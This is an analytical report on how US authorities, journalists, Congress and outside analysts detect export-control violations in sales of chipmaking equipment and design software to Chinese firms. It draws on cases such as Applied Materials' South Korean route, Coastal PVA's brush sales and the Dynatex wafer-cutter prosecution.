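In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 150 criminal investigators to cover every industry and country, and 12 officers abroad. The average field agent had 23 cases according to one passage of the bureau's budget request, or 26 cases and 19 leads according to another. FBI and HSI agents who do similar work usually have six to ten cases.

Congress has since provided more money. BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony by the official who runs it. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $122 million, according to Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that his enforcement officials still had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked Congress to make the following increases for fiscal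 2027:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* supports a funding increase for BIS. But more money won't immediately give BIS experienced investigators, and budgeted positions may be vacant.

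The inspector general's findings support BIS's claim that it is overworked, although an agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to emphasise this. When BIS has a lead but nobody to pursue it, the result for the seller is the same as if the violation had gone undetected.

Most of the new staff would work on cases BIS already knows about or could learn about from others. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* divides the domestic part of the request into 290 agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers. The 57 would probably uncover the most violations per person hired, particularly if they had software to compare buyers' names with the Entity List.

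### Comparing two countries' trade figures

People outside government cannot read individual export declarations, but they can use the totals that customs authorities publish. Every shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's figures and as an import in the other's. Analysts call the paired figures mirror statistics. A large difference between them may mean that someone misdescribed goods or hid their route.

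US trade with China in 2023 illustrates the difficulty. The Census Bureau recorded about $148 billion of goods exports to China, while China's customs administration recorded about $164 billion of imports from the United States. The gap of $16 billion is 11 per cent of the American figure. It would be a mistake to treat that as $16 billion of smuggling, because several ordinary causes can produce a gap:

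- The American figure excludes the cost of shipping goods across the ocean, and the Chinese figure includes freight and insurance. If these added 5 per cent, they would account for about $7 billion of the gap.
- Goods that leave California in late December 2023 reach Shanghai in January 2024, so the two countries count them in different years.
- China attributes an import to the country that made it. American goods that sat in a Singapore warehouse for a year can therefore count as Chinese imports from the United States, although the American exporter declared Singapore as the destination.
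- Goods often pass through Hong Kong, which has its own trade statistics. The United States may record an export to Hong Kong that China records as an import from the United States.

Some differences between the two countries' figures also cancel out. When an American warehouse ships a German pump to China, the United States counts an export to China, but China counts an import from Germany. A small gap therefore does not prove that every shipment complied with the rules.

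The same method works for chipmaking machines, which have their own heading, 8486, in the Harmonized System of tariff codes that nearly all trading countries use. An analyst could compare Japan's reported exports to China under that heading with China's reported imports from Japan, and do the same for the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. Using one heading excludes unrelated goods such as soybeans and aircraft, but it makes timing more important. Some lithography machines cost tens of millions of dollars each, so a few that are at sea at the end of the year can noticeably change both countries' annual totals.

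Countries share tariff codes only up to six digits. At that level, ion implanters are in the same category as lithography and etching machines (8486.20). China has a separate line for implanters, but an analyst needs a matching line from the exporting country to compare its export figures with China's import figures.

### What the figures could have shown about South Korea

Applied Materials' implanters went from Massachusetts to South Korea for completion and then to SMIC. The new route would have changed the trade statistics as follows:

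| Official record | Implanter sent directly | Implanter sent through South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| US exports | To China | To South Korea, as a partly built machine and parts |
| South Korean exports | None | To China, as a finished machine |
| Chinese imports | From the United States | From South Korea or the United States, depending on the declared origin |

If the importer declared the machines as South Korean, which would fit the company's theory that they became South Korean products there, South Korea would have recorded them as exports to China, and China would have recorded them as imports from South Korea. The mirror statistics would have shown no gap, because nobody was hiding the goods from customs in either country.

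A change over time would have been more informative. After March 2021, China's import data for ion implanters might have shown more machines arriving from South Korea and fewer from the United States. Eleven of the 54 machines were shipped in October 2021 alone, enough to stand out in a monthly count of such a specialised product. They would have been almost invisible in broader totals, since all 54 were worth $118.5 million, about 0.3 per cent of the nearly $40 billion of chipmaking machines China imported in 2023.

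Even a clear jump would not have proved a violation. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, regularly send equipment to their large factories in China, and Axcelis, Applied Materials' American rival in implanters, was opening a plant in South Korea at around the same time. Published statistics don't include the buyer's name, and a sale to an unlisted Chinese chipmaker might have been lawful. They also can't show whether a machine labelled South Korean was legally still American, which was the central question in the case.

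If the importer had declared the machines as American, China would have recorded imports from the United States that were missing from US export records for China. But a gap of $118.5 million spread over 15 months is hard to tell apart from differences caused by freight and timing.

BIS could see more than the public could, but its copies of the American declarations covered only the shipment to South Korea. It would have had to get the South Korean export record, which named SMIC, from the company or the South Korean authorities. A visit to the plant might also have revealed where the machines were going, because the company believed its process was lawful and the staff had little reason to lie. BIS had no officer stationed in South Korea even in 2025, although its agents can travel to countries without one.

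### Software, local deliveries and spare parts

Customs data don't cover downloaded software, because export declaration rules exclude electronic transmissions. The best records are those that the design-software vendor and its customer create when someone obtains and runs the software. Design tools normally need a digital key, and in a large company a licence server grants permission to use the software and counts the copies in use.

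| Record | Who usually holds it | What it could show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download log | Vendor | The account and internet address that fetched the software | The user has an alias or connects through another country |
| Key request | Vendor | The computer on which the licence will run | Other people can use that computer remotely |
| Usage log | Customer | Who ran each tool, and when | The log may be in China, out of investigators' reach |
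| Support request | Vendor | Engineers' names and details of their project | A local sales office may enter a false customer name |

If a small design firm in Shenzhen buys ten licences and all its support questions come from email addresses at a listed chipmaker, the vendor has good reason to investigate. Logs might also show that a listed company kept downloading updates after its licence was cancelled. Cadence's records probably revealed the downloads by SMIC and Huawei in a similar way.

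BIS does not routinely receive these logs. It can subpoena them from a vendor, but it must already have a reason to ask. Vendors are in the best position to discover violations from the logs, and BIS would learn what they found only if they reported it. Some customers also keep their design computers off the internet, as the Chinese military university did, so the vendor receives no automatic reports of how they use its tools.

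Deliveries inside China, like those in Exyte's case, leave no new customs record either. Any earlier import record would have listed the importer, perhaps months before anyone knew SMIC would receive the goods.

Spare parts appear in trade data, but often under broad tariff headings. Some parts for chipmaking machines have their own category within heading 8486, but flowmeters and pressure transmitters like Exyte's fall under 9026, together with instruments for water companies and oil refineries. A rise in Chinese imports under 9026 could come from any of those industries. For tracing a toolmaker's parts sales, a customs declaration that names the buyer is much more useful than national trade totals.

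### Coastal PVA

Coastal PVA Technology, a small company in Rocklin, California, makes brushes that clean silicon wafers. Between May 2021 and May 2024, it made 18 unlicensed sales, worth $400,088 in total, to two SMIC companies in Beijing. The brushes were EAR99 goods, and Coastal sold them through two Chinese distributors.

Coastal shipped the brushes to the SMIC companies either directly or through the distributors, according to the charging letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Coastal always knew where they were going. It had no formal export compliance procedures, and when BIS inquired, a senior executive said the company had not known it needed a licence.

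The charging letter does not explain what prompted the inquiry, but the direct shipments are a plausible reason. The average sale was worth about $22,000, far above the $2,500 threshold for export declarations, so Coastal would normally have had to file them. Accurate declarations would have named two companies on the Entity List as recipients, and anyone who searched export declarations for SMIC's name could have found them.

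The timing suggests that such a search, if it happened, was slow. Sales continued for three years, and Coastal stopped only after learning that it needed a licence. But BIS does not say which of the 18 sales went directly to SMIC, so the revealing declarations may have come late in that period. A distributor, a competitor or another company's records could also have led BIS to Coastal.

National trade statistics would almost certainly not have revealed these sales. Brushes that are machine parts share one tariff category, whatever the machine, so Coastal's were probably counted with brushes for street sweepers. Sales of about $133,000 a year would not have visibly changed the totals.

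The settlement may bring further violations to light. According to Arnold & Porter, Coastal must audit its export compliance, give BIS the results within nine months, and disclose any other violations it finds.

### Megaspeed

Officials rarely describe how their own monitoring led to a case, but in November 2026 they did so for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over Nvidia's AI chips. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had noticed suspicious activity through "proactive monitoring of potential sensitive semiconductor diversion" and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice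 Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The end-use check came at least five months after the investigation began, so it did not uncover the case. BIS used it to question a company it already suspected. This matters for the toolmaker cases, because a published account of a visit could easily make it seem that officers had found a violation by chance during a routine inspection.

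The statement does not explain what "proactive monitoring" involved. Officials may have analysed export declarations, or they may have relied on intelligence reports or information from companies. The two departments said they were responding to inaccurate press reports, so they had an interest in showing they had acted early. They announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

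Even so, the statement is better evidence of how a case began than anything BIS has published about Cadence, Applied Materials or Coastal. In it, the government claims to have found a suspicious buyer through its own monitoring and then gone to the supplier for records. BIS could investigate a suspicious buyer of chipmaking tools the same way, but visiting a factory in China would depend on Beijing's approval, whereas Singapore's police helped BIS agents visit Megaspeed.

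## What have journalists, Congress and outside analysts uncovered?

No known case against a toolmaker or design-software vendor seems to have begun with a news story or a congressional inquiry. Reporters have mostly revealed investigations that officials had already opened, and the largest congressional inquiry into toolmakers deliberately did not look for violations. Outsiders have had more success with finished chips. In 2024 a Canadian firm took apart a Huawei processor and found that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, had made part of it. That finding probably alerted officials to a violation.

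| Subject | Published | First known government action | New to the authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phytium's military work and its American software | 7 April 2021 | BIS subpoenas Cadence, February 2021 | Probably not |
| Inquiry into Synopsys | April 2022 | BIS subpoenas Synopsys, by December 2021 | No |
| Inquiry into Applied Materials | November 2023 | Prosecutors subpoena the company, August 2022 | No |
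| Three chipmakers linked to Huawei | 16 October 2024 | BIS puts them on the Entity List, December 2024 | Possibly, but not about a violation |
| TSMC-made chip in a Huawei processor | 22 October 2024 | Commerce questions TSMC, by mid-October 2024 | Probably |
| Five toolmakers' sales to China | 7 October 2025 | None known | Partly, but not about violations |

### How reporters find a sale

Chinese companies have to register their owners and managers, and reporters and congressional staff use these filings to connect firms that appear unrelated. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on toolmakers' sales to China, identified four companies that registered the same man, Yu Hai, as legal representative, manager or director. He is also the legal representative of SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker close to Huawei. The committee also found that one Shenzhen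 state investment company owns SiCarrier and three chipmakers. These filings help establish who is behind a buyer, but they don't show what it bought.

Chinese public bodies often publish notices when they award contracts, and a good notice gives the buyer, product, price and date. These records can reveal sales that officials have not mentioned. Kharon's *Chinese Military Firms Powered by US Semiconductor Chip Design Technology* used public records to identify military-related organizations other than Phytium that bought American EDA tools, with new sales as recently as June 2021. But buyers can keep sensitive purchases out of public tenders, as the military university in the Cadence case had reason to do.

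Job advertisements are weaker evidence. A chipmaker that advertises for a technician to work on a particular model of American etching machine probably owns one, but the advertisement doesn't show when the machine arrived. SMIC bought many of its machines lawfully before BIS restricted exports to the company.

Mirror statistics don't name buyers, but customs records from some countries do, and commercial data firms sell them. The US government keeps export declarations confidential, and the commercial records have gaps in their coverage of China, so reporters are more likely to find a shipment if it passed through a third country with open records.

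Reporters also rely on leaks. If an official leaks news of an investigation, the government already knew about it. An employee who leaks a sales contract may be revealing something that no official has seen. Newspapers protect both kinds of source, so readers often cannot tell which kind a story relies on.

Suppose a reporter finds a notice in which the listed Shanghai chipmaker awards a $200,000 contract for the Ohio firm's gauges. She can check the Entity List, but not whether BIS licensed the sale, because licences are confidential. She asks the company and BIS for comment. BIS declines, but it now knows about the contract. If it sends a subpoena the next week and her story appears a month later, outsiders will conclude from the dates that she reported on an existing investigation, even though her inquiry started it. Comparing dates can therefore understate what reporters discover, though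 probably not by much when the government acted many months before publication.

### The Washington Post and Phytium

*China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (The Washington Post, 7 April 2021) described a supercomputer at a military site in south-west China that simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles. Phytium designed the supercomputer's chips with American software, and a factory in Taiwan made them. A passage reposted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) attributes the account to public documents, former officials and analysts, many of whom declined to be named.

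The supercomputer belonged to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which had been on the Entity List for more than two decades. Phytium was not on the list, so an American vendor could generally sell it design software without a licence unless the vendor knew of a restricted use. Using American software was also not unusual. 3DTested's *U.S. Blacklists Two Major Chinese CPU Developers* quotes a Shanghai consultant who told the Post that every chip design company he had met in China used either Synopsys or Cadence.

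BIS put Phytium on the Entity List the day after the article appeared. Two Republicans, Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Tom Cotton, complained to the Commerce Department that it had acted only after the Post's report (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*). The article is unlikely to have caused the listing, because several departments have to agree on an addition to the list, which normally takes far longer than a day. The Post's questions before publication might have hurried officials along, but they are less likely to explain the subpoena BIS had sent Cadence in February.

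The publicity may have had more effect on Phytium's suppliers. According to The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles*, TSMC stopped making chips for Phytium after the listing, even though US rules did not require it to. TSMC worried about how it would look to make chips that might help design weapons for use against Taiwan.

### The Synopsys inquiry

Synopsys, Cadence's main rival, disclosed that it was under investigation before any newspaper reported it. In its December 2021 annual report, it told investors that it had recently received a BIS subpoena about "transactions with certain Chinese entities". It said it believed it was complying fully with the rules.

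The following April, the Taipei Times (2022) reported details from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said investigators were looking into allegations that Synopsys had worked with affiliates in China to provide chip designs and software to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, for chips that SMIC would make. Synopsys declined to add to its earlier disclosure, and BIS would not confirm an investigation.

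The public learned from the story which Chinese companies were involved, but BIS cannot have found out that way, because it had sent the subpoena at least four months earlier. The story also put pressure on BIS. McCaul said that either companies were wilfully breaking the law or BIS's policies were "riddled with holes", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Responds to Report Alleging U.S. Company Gave Critical Tech*.

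More than four years later, the outcome is still unclear. In its report for the quarter ending in July 2026, Synopsys (2026) mentions "administrative subpoenas" from BIS as an example of the risks of export controls. It leaves them out of the section on legal proceedings, which describes several shareholder lawsuits and says the company knows of no other proceedings that would materially affect the business, so its managers apparently don't expect a large penalty soon. The passage about the subpoenas no longer includes the 2021 statement that Synopsys believed it was in full compliance, but lawyers often trim such statements, so I would not read much into the omission.

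No penalty against Synopsys is publicly known. BIS told reporters in 2022 that it publishes any enforcement action once an investigation ends, but it does not ordinarily publish warning letters or announce that it has dropped a case. The investigation may therefore still be open, or it may have ended without an announcement. BIS's five-year deadline for bringing a case has probably passed for anything Synopsys did before mid-2021, unless the company agreed to pause it.

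### Why investors often hear first

The public usually learns of these investigations from the company itself, because listed companies have to tell investors about material subpoenas. The notice tends to be short, naming the agency and perhaps the country, but seldom the customer or the product. Reporters then look for the missing details.

Applied Materials received a subpoena from federal prosecutors in August 2022 and acknowledged it that October, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Opens Criminal Investigation Into Applied Materials Shipments to China Chipmaker*. Thirteen months later, Reuters reported that prosecutors suspected the company of sending equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars to SMIC through South Korea without licences. Reuters was right about the customer and the route, but BIS eventually valued the shipments at about $126 million.

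*Applied Materials receives multiple subpoenas from US government agencies*, a Tom's Hardware article, quotes a filing that dates a BIS subpoena to November 2023, the month of the Reuters story. The story is unlikely to have prompted BIS, since prosecutors had already issued a subpoena the year before.

### The House inquiry into five toolmakers

In November 2024 the House Select Committee wrote to the five companies that sell most of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) asked each company for:

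- its revenue from China since fiscal 2022, including revenue from licensed sales, restricted companies, state-owned companies and distributors
- every US export licence application since January 2021, with the end users
- the number of machines of each model it had shipped to China each year, and the most advanced chips each model could make
- its 30 largest customers in China
- the size of its export compliance staff there
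- where it made its machines, where it shipped them from, and any plans to move production abroad.

The committee wanted to know whether the rules were strict enough, and wrote that its investigation "did not seek, address, or focus on any potential illegal activity". An investigator could still use the answers it collected to look for violations. If an American toolmaker had earned $50 million from a listed chipmaker in a year when it held no licence for that customer, the investigator could ask it to explain the revenue.

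The inquiry took 11 months and relied mostly on the companies' own figures, which the committee assumed were accurate. The committee also used Chinese corporate records and other public information, and showed each company the findings about it. In February 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025) publicly criticised Lam for missing agreed deadlines, but the committee's final report describes all five companies as cooperative.

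The five companies earned $38 billion from China in their 2024 fiscal years, which was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue. The share was as high as 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron, and was 36 per cent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, which it defined as those on the Entity List or either of two other US government lists, along with their known affiliates. The figures below are for companies that were already restricted when they bought the equipment.

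| Seller | Sales to restricted companies, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA combined | $0.79 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |

These sales total about $5 billion, or 13 per cent of the five companies' revenue from China. They sold much more to companies that the US government restricted later. Lam's sales to companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, while its sales to already restricted companies fell by about $900 million. The committee suggested that Lam may have moved business from restricted customers to substitutes that BIS had not yet listed.

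### Lawful sales and unlawful ones

The committee did not allege an unlawful sale in any of its seven findings. The $5 billion total has several lawful explanations. ASML and Tokyo Electron make most of their machines outside the reach of US licensing rules. American companies can sell to a listed chipmaker with a licence, and BIS granted many. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, of which BIS approved 110 and denied 22. Another applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and denied five. Two of the three lists the committee used do not restrict exports. One limits investment, and the other identifies companies with military links.

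Lam's sales to the substitute customers were also lawful if those customers were not yet listed and no other control applied. The sales might not have been lawful if Lam had known that a customer would pass its machines to a listed chipmaker, but the committee did not claim that it did.

In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences to send items to its repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers linked to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications when the committee reviewed them. ASML could still send most parts from the Netherlands without a US licence, so the lack of approval does not show that it stopped servicing those customers, or that any servicing was unlawful.

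The committee came closest to alleging violations in its recommendations, where it wrote that advanced Chinese chip factories "have likely acquired" equipment and components in breach of export controls. It used this claim to argue that companies should need a licence to service machines in those factories. The claim is about the buyers, and the committee did not present it as one of its findings.

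Reuters wrote in *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) that Chinese chipmakers had bought the $38 billion of equipment "without breaking the law". That goes further than the committee, which had not checked whether the sales were lawful. A few months later, BIS penalised Applied Materials for its shipments to SMIC. At least seven of the machines in those shipments left South Korea in April and June 2022, within the period the committee studied. At the average price, they were worth about $15 million. The committee's revenue totals probably include them, but the totals are too large for anyone to have picked them out.

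Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. Some said Chinese sales rose because customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, which allowed the toolmakers to ship delayed Chinese orders. Mark Dougherty, who runs Tokyo Electron's American business, told Reuters that the industry's sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, and welcomed more coordination between the American and Japanese governments.

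An earlier letter from the committee's leaders may have had a more direct effect. In October 2024 they told the Commerce Department that SwaySure, SiEn and a third chipmaker, Pengxinxu, appeared to belong to a secret network supplying Huawei. BIS listed all three that December. But Bloomberg had written about such a network a year before the letter, and BIS may already have been preparing the listings. The letter also concerned who should be on the list, and the listings restricted future sales without making past ones unlawful.

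### What a teardown can prove

Analysts can also study the chips themselves. In a teardown, they buy a product, remove the chip's packaging with heat or acid, and photograph the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. They cut through the die and use an electron microscope to measure the transistors and wiring. Each chipmaker's process produces characteristic dimensions and materials, so analysts can compare the results with chips from known factories.

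In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian teardown firm, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC had needed a US licence to make such chips for Huawei since 2020 and said it had stopped supplying Huawei that year. TechInsights told TSMC about the die before the news became public. TSMC alerted the Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

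The teardown may not have come before Commerce's inquiry. On 17 October, five days before the press reported the TechInsights finding, the technology news site The Information reported that Commerce had been asking TSMC about Huawei. Officials may have had their own suspicions, or they may have been following up on what TechInsights had told TSMC privately. Either way, the die was strong physical evidence that a chip from TSMC had reached Huawei.

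The teardown showed which factory had made the die, and TSMC identified the customer from its records. A contract chipmaker uses a separate set of masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, for each design and knows who ordered them. Once TSMC knew which die to look for, it could search its orders.

A teardown would rarely expose a toolmaker in the same way. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps on many machines, and an ion implanter delivered unlawfully in 2021 leaves much the same result as an identical one delivered lawfully in 2019. When TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, it found an advanced processor made by SMIC. The processor showed how far SMIC had progressed, but SMIC could have made it with machines bought before the restrictions or under licence. Analysts may be able to infer from measurements what type of lithography machine a factory used,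 but not its serial number or delivery date. Engineers inside the factory can trace a wafer through individual machines using production logs, which outsiders don't have.

Design software is just as hard to trace. Analysts may recognise a block of circuitry that an American vendor licenses to chip designers, which would suggest where it came from. But they cannot tell from the silicon whether the designer had a valid licence, whether it obtained the block before BIS listed the designer, or whose account it used to run the software. Investigators need the vendor's records of downloads and software keys, or the customer's usage logs, to find out.

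## What have the Disruptive Technology Strike Force and foreign prosecutors found?

The US Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to pursue illegal transfers of advanced technology. It does not seem to have charged a toolmaker or a design-software vendor. Most of its defendants are brokers accused of buying American goods for Russia, China or Iran, and a few are employees accused of stealing from their employers. The case against Han Li and Lin Chen, the clearest American prosecution over a chipmaking machine, began before the Strike Force existed. Foreign prosecutors have brought cases involving equipment makers and their former staff, mostly over information rather than machines.

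### Who belongs to the Strike Force

The Justice Department's National Security Division and BIS lead the Strike Force. It also includes the FBI and HSI, and it started with 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 regions, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. The regions include San Jose, near the headquarters of the big American toolmakers and EDA vendors, and Boston, near the plant where Applied Materials builds ion implanters. Within a year the Strike Force had added teams in North Carolina, Texas and Georgia, as well as the Pentagon's criminal investigators.

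Prosecutors and agents in each region are meant to work together on export cases from an early stage, because a BIS agent who understands the licensing rules, for example, may lack the FBI's access to intelligence.

The departments that launched the Strike Force also promised to build investigations with "advanced data analytics and all-source intelligence". CyberScoop reported in May 2023 that the Strike Force shared data and intelligence with its members, but officials have published little about what the data are or which cases resulted from them. BIS's specialists were still searching export records by hand in the Strike Force's first year, so the analytics, at least at BIS, may have been less advanced than the announcement implied.

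Matthew Olsen, who led the National Security Division and co-led the Strike Force, did not expect it to stop every transfer. "We're not going to get to zero," he said when he announced its first cases.

### Whom it has charged

The Strike Force's first five cases, which included four arrests, were announced in May 2023, three months after it was formed, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases*. Export investigations usually take much longer than that, so agents had probably opened most of these before the Strike Force existed. The label "Strike Force case" is therefore weak evidence about who discovered a case.

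By February 2024 the total was 14. The figures below come from the Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024), and the split between the last two columns is based on its description of each case.

| Destination | Cases | Illegal buying or shipping | Theft of company information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Iran | 3 | 3 | 0 |
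| Total | 14 | 11 | 3 |

The department names 23 defendants in these cases, all individuals. Several allegedly sent chips to Russia, including a businessman accused of exporting hundreds of thousands through companies in China and elsewhere. None is accused of exporting a chipmaking machine.

The four China cases have little to do with chip toolmaking. One concerns accelerometers, sensors used in aircraft and weapons. In the other three, prosecutors accused former employees of taking files on missile detection, self-driving cars and manufacturing software. The department describes the programs in the last case only as "advanced manufacturing software", not as chip design tools. The defendant, Liming Li, allegedly used his former employers' technology to market his own company to Chinese businesses. The alleged offence is theft of trade secrets. An EDA vendor that sells its own software to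 a listed buyer commits a different offence, for which the vendor itself is liable.

The Strike Force announced five more prosecutions in September 2024. A year later, the New York Law Journal's *In the ‘Strike Zone’* counted at least 20 charged cases, more than half of them with Russia as the final destination. The defendants ranged from people carrying goods to Iran in their luggage to networks of shell companies. The article describes American suppliers mainly as businesses that buyers deceived or employees stole from. It mentions no charges against a toolmaker or design-software vendor.

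### A wafer cutter for Chengdu GaStone

Chengdu GaStone Technology was a Chinese company with a factory for microwave chips, which can be used in radar and electronic warfare. BIS put it on the Entity List on 1 August 2014. Prosecutors later said the restrictions were meant to stop the illicit purchase of technology for military use in China.

A factory like GaStone's prints many chips on each wafer and then has to separate them. One way is to scratch lines between the chips with a diamond and snap the wafer along the lines. Dynatex International, a small company in Santa Rosa, California, makes a machine called the DTX-150 that does this. GaStone could not lawfully receive one without a US licence.

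The indictment alleges that Han Li and Lin Chen, both Chinese nationals, conspired between at least May 2015 and August 2018 to get around that requirement. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme*, they presented a trading company, Jiangsu Hantang International (JHI), as both the purchaser and the end user. They also told Dynatex to make sure the sale's export information did not list GaStone as the final recipient.

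Chen has since admitted part of this in a plea agreement. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*, which summarises the agreement, Chen acted for JHI and knew by 4 December 2015 that GaStone could not receive the machine without a licence. About six days later, Chen and a co-defendant arranged to sell GaStone a DTX-150 and ship it to China in JHI's name.

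The public learned of the case more than eight years after that sale:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | BIS puts GaStone on the Entity List |
| December 2015 | Chen arranges the sale through JHI |
| August 2018 | The alleged conspiracy ends |
| 1 December 2020 | A grand jury indicts Chen |
| 24 April 2024 | Agents arrest Chen in Chicago, and a court unseals the indictment the next day |
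| October 2024 | Chen pleads guilty |
| 28 January 2025 | Date set for sentencing |

The indictment probably stayed sealed because the defendants were out of reach. Publishing it would have warned them not to travel to the United States. Li, whom prosecutors believed to be in China when they announced the arrest, may never face trial.

Prosecutors charged both defendants with conspiracy, smuggling, causing false export information to be filed and an unlawful export, but Chen pleaded guilty only to causing the unlawful export. The outcome of the sentencing hearing has received little publicity.

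### How agents may have found the order

None of the Justice Department's announcements explains how agents learned of the sale, and the date of the indictment reveals little about when they did. Prosecutors generally had five years to bring charges, so the deadline for a December 2015 sale was probably only days or weeks away when the grand jury indicted. Prosecutors may have sought the indictment then because time was running out, and agents could already have known about the machine for years.

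An earlier investigation of GaStone is the most plausible source. In 2018 prosecutors charged Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer who had been GaStone's president, with scheming to obtain an American company's microwave chips. The Department of Justice alleged that he and another man hid their plan to send the company's technology to China, and that the chips went to GaStone. Shih received 63 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*. The court also ordered him to pay $362,698 to the tax authorities, so investigators had evidently examined his finances.

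No published document connects the wafer-cutter case to the Shih case, but the Shih investigation may have led agents to the machine. Agents examining GaStone's purchases for that investigation had good reason to ask how the company had equipped its factory, and the alleged wafer-cutter conspiracy ended in August 2018, a few months after the charges against Shih became public. Agents could also have heard about the machine separately.

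Dynatex is another possible source, since a supplier told to keep a company's name off the export papers has reason to suspect that something is wrong. The announcements contain no allegation against Dynatex and no mention of a report from it.

There is also weak evidence that a lead may have come from customs. In the local prosecutors' announcement, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested In U.S. For Alleged Role In Scheme*, the head of HSI's San Francisco office thanks U.S. Customs and Border Protection among the agencies that helped. Customs officers might have noticed the shipment, or only supplied records or watched for Chen's arrival. A search of export declarations for GaStone's name would not have found the machine if the declaration named JHI, as the defendants allegedly intended.

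The first lead, whatever it was, cannot have come from the Strike Force, because the grand jury had indicted Chen more than two years before the departments created the group. The departments also did not credit the Strike Force when they announced the arrest.

### Cadence, Applied Materials and the Strike Force today

The government does not appear to have ever credited the Strike Force with the Cadence or Applied Materials case. Both investigations began before February 2023, so the Strike Force did not discover either one. BIS presents the two settlements as its own achievements in its annual report for fiscal 2025. The New York Law Journal article, published two months after Cadence agreed to plead guilty, does not include Cadence in its history of the Strike Force's prosecutions.

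The Strike Force could still have helped with the later stages. The Justice Department sent Cadence its own subpoena in November 2023, nine months after the Strike Force began. BIS, the FBI and the National Security Division, which are the Strike Force's core members, all worked on the case, but they had cooperated on export cases for years before the Strike Force existed.

The Strike Force's status in 2026 is unclear. In February 2025, the Trump administration disbanded a related group, Task Force KleptoCapture, which had pursued Russia-related sanctions and export cases. The Strike Force continued, and in April 2025 the government credited it with charges over drone parts for Iran. In September 2025, the New York Law Journal described it as still operating and suggested its focus might shift from Russia to China.

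The cooperation that the Strike Force was set up to provide has continued, whether or not under that name. The two departments behind it worked together on the Megaspeed investigation, for example. A chip supplier would probably notice little difference if the Strike Force quietly closed.

### How an intelligence report becomes a criminal case

Intelligence agencies can learn of a purchase without contacting the American seller. For example, an agency might intercept a message in which the listed Shanghai chipmaker asks a broker in Nanjing to order gauges from the Ohio firm. The agency would want the sale stopped, but if prosecutors presented the message in court, the chipmaker would learn that its messages can be intercepted.

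The agency may therefore pass the FBI only the broker's name and a rough date. Agents then look for evidence they can use openly. They subpoena the Ohio firm for the broker's orders, trace the payment through American banks, and obtain a warrant for any email account the broker has with an American provider. If an email in that account names the chipmaker, prosecutors can base the indictment on it.

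The indictment will describe orders, payments and emails, but not the intercepted message. A trial might not reveal it either, because federal law allows a judge to review classified material privately and approve a substitute to give the defence.

Intelligence agencies already watch Chinese weapons programmes, so they have some chance of detecting a sale to a military university or a maker of radar chips. They have less reason to notice cleaning brushes or flowmeters going to a commercial factory. The Strike Force's emphasis on intelligence therefore probably helps most with sales to military buyers and least with the small EAR99 sales that make up several of the published toolmaker cases.

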